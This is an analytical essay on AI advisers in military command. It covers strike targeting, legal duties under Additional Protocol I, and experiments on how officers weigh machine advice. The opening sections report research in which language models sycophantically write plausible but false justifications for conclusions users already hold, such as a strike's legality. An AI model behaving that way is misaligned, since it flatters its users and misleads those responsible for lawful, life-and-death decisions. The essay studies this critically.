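A commander who has already decided to attack may want reasons more than advice. A military AI adviser warned the journalist Katrina Manson that, depending on how someone asks, a chatbot could easily give several false reasons for a strike or raid the person already wants, along the lines of "here's why this strike is valid and legal". Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website on behavioral ethics, quotes the passage from Manson's 2026 book. The warning comes from one unnamed person and does not describe a strike that went ahead on such reasoning.

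Research on language models makes the warning plausible. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that reasoning models write plausible justifications for users' wrong suggestions, and that the agreement builds gradually as they reason. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), having models reason before answering made sycophantic answers less common. But models often supported the remaining ones with arguments that looked coherent despite calculation errors, contradictions or one-sided evidence. A military lawyer might find such an argument harder to reject than a bare assertion that the strike is lawful.

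A bad justification can also mislead the next system that reads it. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models probability exercises along with suggested answers that were wrong. Performance fell by 34 percent when the suggestion came with a mistaken solution that a model had written earlier, compared with 11 and 7 percent for two other ways of presenting it. A headquarters therefore shouldn't count on a second language model to catch a faulty justification for a strike, especially if the model reads the justification before the evidence.

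Officers have always been able to find reasons for what their commander wants. Ethics Unwrapped mentions an American drone strike that killed ten civilians, apparently without AI. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. But a staff officer needs time to write a justification, and may refuse to sign one he thinks is false. With software, someone can get five justifications in a minute and keep rewording the request until one is good enough. Unless the system logs every prompt, nobody reading the file will know about the earlier attempts.

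Commanders may not notice the problem on their own. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them less biased. One precaution would be to request the case against the strike in a separate session and have an officer who doesn't know what the commander wants compare the two cases.

### An adviser with no career to protect

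Software has advantages over a staff officer when a commander wants to ask questions, because it has no promotion to lose and hasn't spent all night on the ford plan. If the commander asks for three more options at four in the morning, tired planners may produce three variations on the ford, while software can generate new plans in minutes. A junior officer can also ask it something he would be embarrassed to ask the chief of staff. A detection model's score for an image doesn't depend on the viewer's rank.

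Language models have no careers to protect, which removes one cause of deference, but they still defer. As Islam and colleagues note, researchers commonly attribute sycophancy to training that rewards agreement over truthfulness. A sycophantic model can behave like an ambitious captain, but engineers can measure its sycophancy, while an army would have trouble testing its captains as thoroughly. The worst of the five models gave in about three and a half times as often as the best, so an army could choose its software partly by how often it gives in.

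### When a commander can do without an explanation

Pfaff, a retired colonel who directs the War College's research department, doesn't think commanders need complete explanations. They already rely on tools they don't fully understand, because people have calibrated those tools and the organization has a culture of checking and challenge. He also doubts that people can always explain their own best judgments. In the Vicksburg campaign of the American Civil War, Ulysses Grant left his supply lines behind, against accepted principles. Neither he nor his subordinate William Sherman could work out beforehand whether this would succeed.

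But Grant was the commander, and he took the risk on his own judgment. If his staff had advised him to abandon his supplies and couldn't explain why, they would have been asking him to take the same risk on their judgment.

Pfaff's most useful point is that the right basis for trust depends on whether anyone can check the answer. People can usually check whether the object in the orchard is a launcher, so the model's past accuracy is a reasonable guide. Nobody can know in advance whether the ford plan will work, and even the outcome may not show whether it was a good plan, since the best plan available can fail and a bad one can succeed.

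For judgments like these, Pfaff proposes that staffs assess a machine's hypothesis without relying on the software's explanation of it. Officers would score how well the hypothesis explains the evidence compared with its rivals, and whether it is consistent with what they already know. They would also consider whether it fits the current situation and is strong enough to act on, given how much risk the commander will accept. This takes time, and Pfaff doesn't test whether it leads to better decisions.

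Pfaff's overall standard is whether people and machines together fit their environment better than their competitors do. That makes sense for a contest between two armies, but not for deciding whether a building is a school. An army could understand the battlefield better than its enemy and still be wrong about that building. People can find out what the building is, so by his own reasoning somebody should check.

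### Who answers for the framing

Staff officers are also answerable in the sense that they can face consequences for careless or dishonest work. They have legal duties of their own, too. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and refrain from an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but customary law imposes similar duties.

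Because the article mentions planning, the duties don't fall only on the commander. An officer who plans a strike on a building can't leave all the checking to the general who approves it. It is debatable whether a junior analyst who contributes one photograph is planning an attack.

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the common view that such systems merely assist people. Using Israel's reported practice in Gaza as their case, they argue that the systems increasingly help to identify, select and nominate targets, and that this could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. If they are right, some of the planning that Article 57 regulates is moving from people, who have legal duties, to software, which has none.

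The duties remain, because humans are ultimately responsible for complying with the law (Dorsey 2025, *Proportionality under Pressure*). But fewer people may have to fulfil them. If ten officers each nominate 10 buildings, each officer has 10 to verify before the commander sees them. If software nominates all 100 and a single officer reviews them, that officer has 100 to verify.

Critics can also claim that the people who designed the software are out of reach. That is partly right. An engineer who trained a detection model two years before a war was not planning an attack in any ordinary sense, so Article 57 probably doesn't apply. A company engineer at the headquarters who adjusts the threshold for that night's target list is much closer to planning one.

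In his essay for the Modern War Institute, Santoro replies that responsibility can extend to everyone who designs, buys, tests or deploys a system, though not equally. Armed forces already distinguish between honest mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. He would likewise distinguish an engineer who followed established protocols from one who ignored a known fault, and a procurement officer who evaluated the system rigorously from one who didn't. He thinks the legal frameworks for this already exist, but that somebody has to extend them deliberately to the new roles.

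Santoro's proposal is most convincing for procurement officers, because they are already subject to military or government discipline. It is harder to apply to a company's engineers, whom military courts normally can't try. An army would have to rely on contracts and civilian courts, and American courts have often protected contractors from lawsuits over designs that the government approved. Designers could in principle be held responsible, but this would probably require different contracts and perhaps different laws.

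Punishing an engineer later also doesn't help a commander who has a question now. But designers can sometimes answer, since soldiers who noticed a Maven algorithm performing poorly after a change in the weather did reach its developers. A contract could require the company to keep someone on call and to list the conditions in which the model is known to fail. This would give the commander some of what a staff officer in the next room provides.

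Pfaff describes a dilemma about the commander's responsibility. Commanders may avoid systems they can't fully understand if armies hold them responsible for what they should have known, but a system's opacity could become an excuse for human failure if they are responsible only for what they can know. Armies could reduce the problem by judging commanders partly on what they asked. A commander can't trace how a neural network reached its score, but can ask where it was tested, how many real targets it missed, and when someone last confirmed a building's use.

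### Guidance and thresholds

Commanders can also influence in advance the options they will see, by giving guidance to a staff or setting a system's thresholds. Staff officers interpret that guidance and can raise questions about it. An officer whose commander wants to keep the fighting away from the town can ask whether that includes the mill on its edge, or report that an important target lies just inside the limit. Software won't prompt the commander to reconsider a threshold once rockets start landing on the brigade.

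The commander can try out a numerical threshold before choosing it. The staff could run yesterday's images at 0.7 and at 0.8 and show exactly which items appear or disappear. It would be much harder to work out which plans the staff would have drafted if the commander had worded the guidance differently.

Dorsey worries that numbers can replace the judgment they are supposed to support. One of her examples is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a preset number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike typically needs approval from a more senior officer. A cutoff of five doesn't make four deaths acceptable, because the legal test is whether the harm is excessive for the particular target, and four deaths could be far too many for one parked truck. If software removed every strike above five and labeled the rest as cleared, it would be treating a rule about who must approve a strike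 as a test of whether the strike is lawful. A staff officer who understood the purpose of the rule could still object to bombing the truck, even though the expected deaths were below the cutoff.

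## How officers respond to human and machine advice

The argument from precedent assumes that officers treat a machine's advice roughly as they treat a colleague's. If they do, the habits they learned from working with a staff should carry over to software. But they may give a machine's advice too much weight (automation bias) or reject it even when it deserves trust (algorithm aversion).

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the most direct test. In May 2025 they gave an aircraft-identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

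### One aircraft at a time

Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds, each participant judged ten aircraft from partly hidden pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. They gave a first answer, usually received advice, and then gave a final answer.

The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right or wrong. This produced eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice. The table shows how often participants changed their answer after advice.

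| Adviser | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Cadets changed their answers about as often for the algorithm as for the analyst. With roughly a thousand trials of each kind, a true difference of more than about three percentage points is unlikely. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two kinds of adviser. The cadets seem to have cared more about how well tested the adviser was than about whether it was a machine, which is what an army would want. How often each group changed its answers is less certain, because a summary table in the paper gives overall rates about twice as high, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public.

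In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets made a mistake by following the AI in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9 percent. When counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

The paper gives no matching rates for wrong advice from the human analyst, although that comparison is the most relevant to the argument from precedent. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, about what guessing would produce. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They think West Point's training may explain it but acknowledge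 that they can't prove this.

The finding on algorithm aversion is harder to accept. The paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, and the public in 45.1 percent. It describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the cadets' total of 516 almost exactly matches the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). The count therefore seems to include cadets who already agreed with the AI. Since the paper defines following advice as switching to it, a cadet who kept a correct answer would count as averse to algorithms. The researchers concede that they can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

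The cadets were also not yet officers, and nothing was at stake. The advice was wrong about half the time, so they had little reason to become complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. An officer whose software has been right for six months may be much more inclined to stop checking it.

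Other work on the American military mostly concerns attitudes. Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow studied cadets' views of AI and future war in 2024, and in 2025 Lushenko published an experiment on trust in AI in the "war room". Kahn and colleagues say this work shows that some military samples trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding" of its proper use and oversight. The cadets in their own study were similar. They were more likely than the public to find AI exciting, but on balance they disagreed that it is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed.

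Lushenko's 2025 study was a conjoint experiment, in which people judge hypothetical cases whose features the researcher varies. This method is good for finding out what would make officers trust a system, but it doesn't show what they would do with a wrong recommendation while on duty in the middle of the night.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked trainee Australian officers to decide whether to shoot. Each played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remotely operated weapon. In 12 clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera. Text labels imitating those of a vision AI were correct, incorrect or absent.

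The labels made no significant difference to the 54 trainees in the first round. The researchers suspected that the pictures were too clear for anyone to need a label, so they blurred the clips and tested 27 other trainees. Again they found no significant effect. The object the stranger held mattered much more, at least in one set of clips. For a stranger in military clothing with a wrong label, replacing a rifle with an oddly shaped camera cut the estimated chance of a correct decision from 94 to 32 percent, even in the clear version.

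The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of labels. For a blurred figure in military clothing with a rifle, the chance of a correct decision in the researchers' model is 87 percent with a wrong label and 70 percent with no label. This difference is probably noise, since wrong labels are unlikely to help. But if a gap of 17 points can be noise, an experiment with 27 people could easily miss a real effect of the same size.

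The trainees' answers also suggest that they noticed the labels. Many said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. For the blurred clips, they said wrong labels had harmed their decision in 45 percent of cases. No trainee received the same labels from a human spotter, so the experiment can't show whether they would have forgiven a colleague's mistakes more easily.

### Starting from the machine's suggestion

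Someone deciding whether to shoot can ignore the label and look at the stranger, but a planner has to produce a plan, and seeing a finished one first may change what the planner looks at. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested this with 30 airline pilots rerouting flights around storms. Ten pilots sketched their own routes while the computer calculated fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer to find a route within limits they set, such as no more than light turbulence. For the last ten, the computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

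In the first case, nine of the ten pilots in each of the two groups that could get a route from the computer chose the computer's route. Only two of the ten pilots who had to sketch their routes chose it, and six sketchers flew farther from the storm. Four sketchers worked out detailed routes on both sides of the storm, which none of the other 20 pilots did. All the routes were reasonable, but the sketchers who kept farther away mentioned that the forecast might be wrong.

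Layton and colleagues think "overreliance" is a shallow label for this. A pilot sketching a route had to choose the next leg at one waypoint, so he zoomed in, saw how close the direct leg came to the storm, and considered what would happen if the storm moved. A pilot looking at a finished route on a national map had no reason to examine that point. The researchers hadn't foreseen the effect in this case either.

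The sketchers did worse in the next case, where the winds favored going north. Four of the ten went south, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer, and three of the sketchers never looked at the map of winds. All but one of the 20 pilots with more computer help went north. The computer's suggestions therefore helped when they accounted for something the pilots might miss, but they also made pilots less likely to think about uncertainty that the computer ignored.

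No pilot in the experiment received a finished route from a colleague, but such a route might have had the same effect. A commander who reads a staff's finished plan doesn't work through it step by step either. The commander of the 101st Airborne brigade avoided this problem by helping to develop the courses of action.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. One team had the planning platform Donovan, running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The organizers at first discouraged the team from using it because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. As soon as the organizers allowed it, the players asked Donovan for a solution. Its plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, which the players noticed only after 30 minutes. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly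 lost the game because of the delay.

They judged the plan and the team's reaction themselves, and didn't measure how many different options the team considered. They also had no comparison team that received the same flawed plan from a respected colonel. They call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", which is fair. It shows that such deference can happen among trained officers, but not how often, or whether a machine produces more of it than a senior colleague would.

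Another exercise that month suggests the opposite. Army strategists used Donovan while they worked out an American response to a Chinese cyberattack, and they settled on a policy far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. But neither the officers nor the software brought up Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought they should have considered. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models can't reason about situations without precedent. One exercise is weak evidence for that, especially as the officers missed Taiwan too and nobody had mentioned it to the software. A safer conclusion is that officers can't count on software to point out what they have forgotten.

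### Faster plans and better plans

The US Air Force has compared human and software planners in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second, in August 2025, human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action for striking a set of targets, and AI tools took about eight seconds to produce ten, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The AI tools were about 400 times faster per plan, although some of their plans would not have worked.

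Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that the machines created 30 times more options than human-only teams. Ten plans is only about three times as many as three, so the 30-times figure presumably counts something else. Neither figure measures variety. Ten plans that send different aircraft along the same route might count as only one course of action under the Army's test that options be distinguishable.

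In the third experiment, that autumn, 97 percent of the best AI tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human planners' plans, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account. The human planners typically took around 19 minutes, while the AI tools took less than one. The planners came from the American, Canadian and British forces, and the problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a drifting warship.

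The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, and neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains how it scored them or whether the judges knew who had written which plan. The 97 percent figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent figure is for human planners in general, so the best human team presumably did better than 48 percent.

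Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the program behind the experiments, gave Breaking Defense several other reasons for caution. Most of the participants had trained for air operations, but they had an hour to solve problems that also involved other domains, such as space and cyberspace. They worked under deliberately stressful conditions with unfamiliar, unclassified data, after reading about 20 pages of documents. The AI tools received the same documents, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and reworked the text so that its software could use them. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

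The result still matters because real staffs also face unfamiliar problems with too much to read and too little time. It suggests that software can quickly turn well-prepared data into workable plans. But the published results cover only the plans' speed and validity, not whether they differed substantially from one another or how a commander would respond to them. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the AI's output "80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. The flight-planning experiment gives some reason to worry that people who start from a finished plan may miss things they would otherwise have looked for.

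*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by an instructor and a student at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, describes a trial there that tested only mission analysis. Fourteen students did the analysis by the usual method, while two others used AI agents built on a Palantir platform. The larger group took about five hours, or about 70 person-hours. The pair took two hours, or four person-hours, and spent half of that time setting up the agents.

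The article rates the AI team's briefing as 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that relied heavily on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. It doesn't say who judged this. Because 100 percent meant an exact match with the human staff's work, the scale measures resemblance rather than quality. If the AI had spotted a threat that all 14 students missed, its score could have gone down. The article describes the AI team's problem and mission statements as clearer than the students', but the trial compared only one AI team with one human team. It measured time and similarity, and stopped before there were any courses of action to compare.

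Even so, the agents did some of the framing by drafting the mission statement and proposing the criteria for evaluating courses of action. The paper mentions the danger that a fluent draft could hide disagreements over priorities that a human staff would have argued out. It says human checking deals with this, but the trial didn't test that.

Officers may also consult software most when they are least able to check it. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, report on a year of exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College in which some students could use a language model. Students used it most during mission analysis and when working outside their own specialty. One artillery officer was much keener to use it when planning supplies. In the largest exercise, where many students worked in their own fields, they felt less need for it, and planning groups often asked each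 other instead. Chapa and Cantu relied on surveys and usage records and didn't assess the quality of the plans. But if the pattern is general, officers would use a model most on subjects where they might miss mistakes that they would probably catch in their own field.

### Testing a whole list

The evidence gives the argument from precedent some support when the advice is about a single target. The West Point cadets changed their minds about as readily for a machine as for a person, and they paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. This doesn't show that serving officers would respond the same way to a list of targets that software has selected and ranked.

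The cadets answered before they saw any advice, whereas someone approving a list usually sees the machine's answer first, and the flight-planning results suggest that the order matters. If an officer went along with the software on 8.3 percent of the 49 false targets in the invented list of 169, as the cadets did with false advice, he would wrongly approve about four. That rate may not hold for an officer who sees the machine's answer first. Hiding the machine's score at first, as Talbert proposes, would bring targeting closer to the conditions at West Point.

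The cadets also couldn't make the mistake that worries Talbert most, which is failing to notice a target that the software left out. Every participant saw the aircraft in question and didn't have to consider whether there was another one. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure errors of omission.

A better experiment would give serving officers identical options and vary only the stated source. Each officer would review a list of 40 targets and a set of three courses of action, and researchers would say, at random, that a staff or a piece of software had prepared them. The list would contain several false targets and omit a real launcher that appears in the background reports, and the courses of action would omit a workable plan. Comparing the results for the list and the courses of action would show whether officers respond to the machine or to the format. If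 they approve lists carelessly regardless of the stated source, the format is the problem.

Besides approvals, researchers should record details such as how long officers spend on each option, which false targets they catch, and whether they ask what is missing. Afterwards, the officers would explain their choices to judges who don't know which source each officer was told about. Some officers could assess the raw evidence before seeing the list, to test whether the order matters.

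The experiment would need far more people than the Australian one. Suppose 30 percent of officers ask what is missing from a list when told that a staff made it, and 20 percent ask when told that software did. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive, researchers would need 7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 290 officers in each group, or 580 in all. The 7.84 comes from the 80 percent and 5 percent figures.

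Changing who is credited with the options would test only how officers react to the source's name, but a staff and a machine also differ in how officers can question them. In a second round, officers could ask about the options and receive the same scripted answers, either from a person in the room or on a screen. If officers asked fewer questions when using the screen, commanders could lose part of the check that a staff briefing provides, even when the software's options and answers are just as good.
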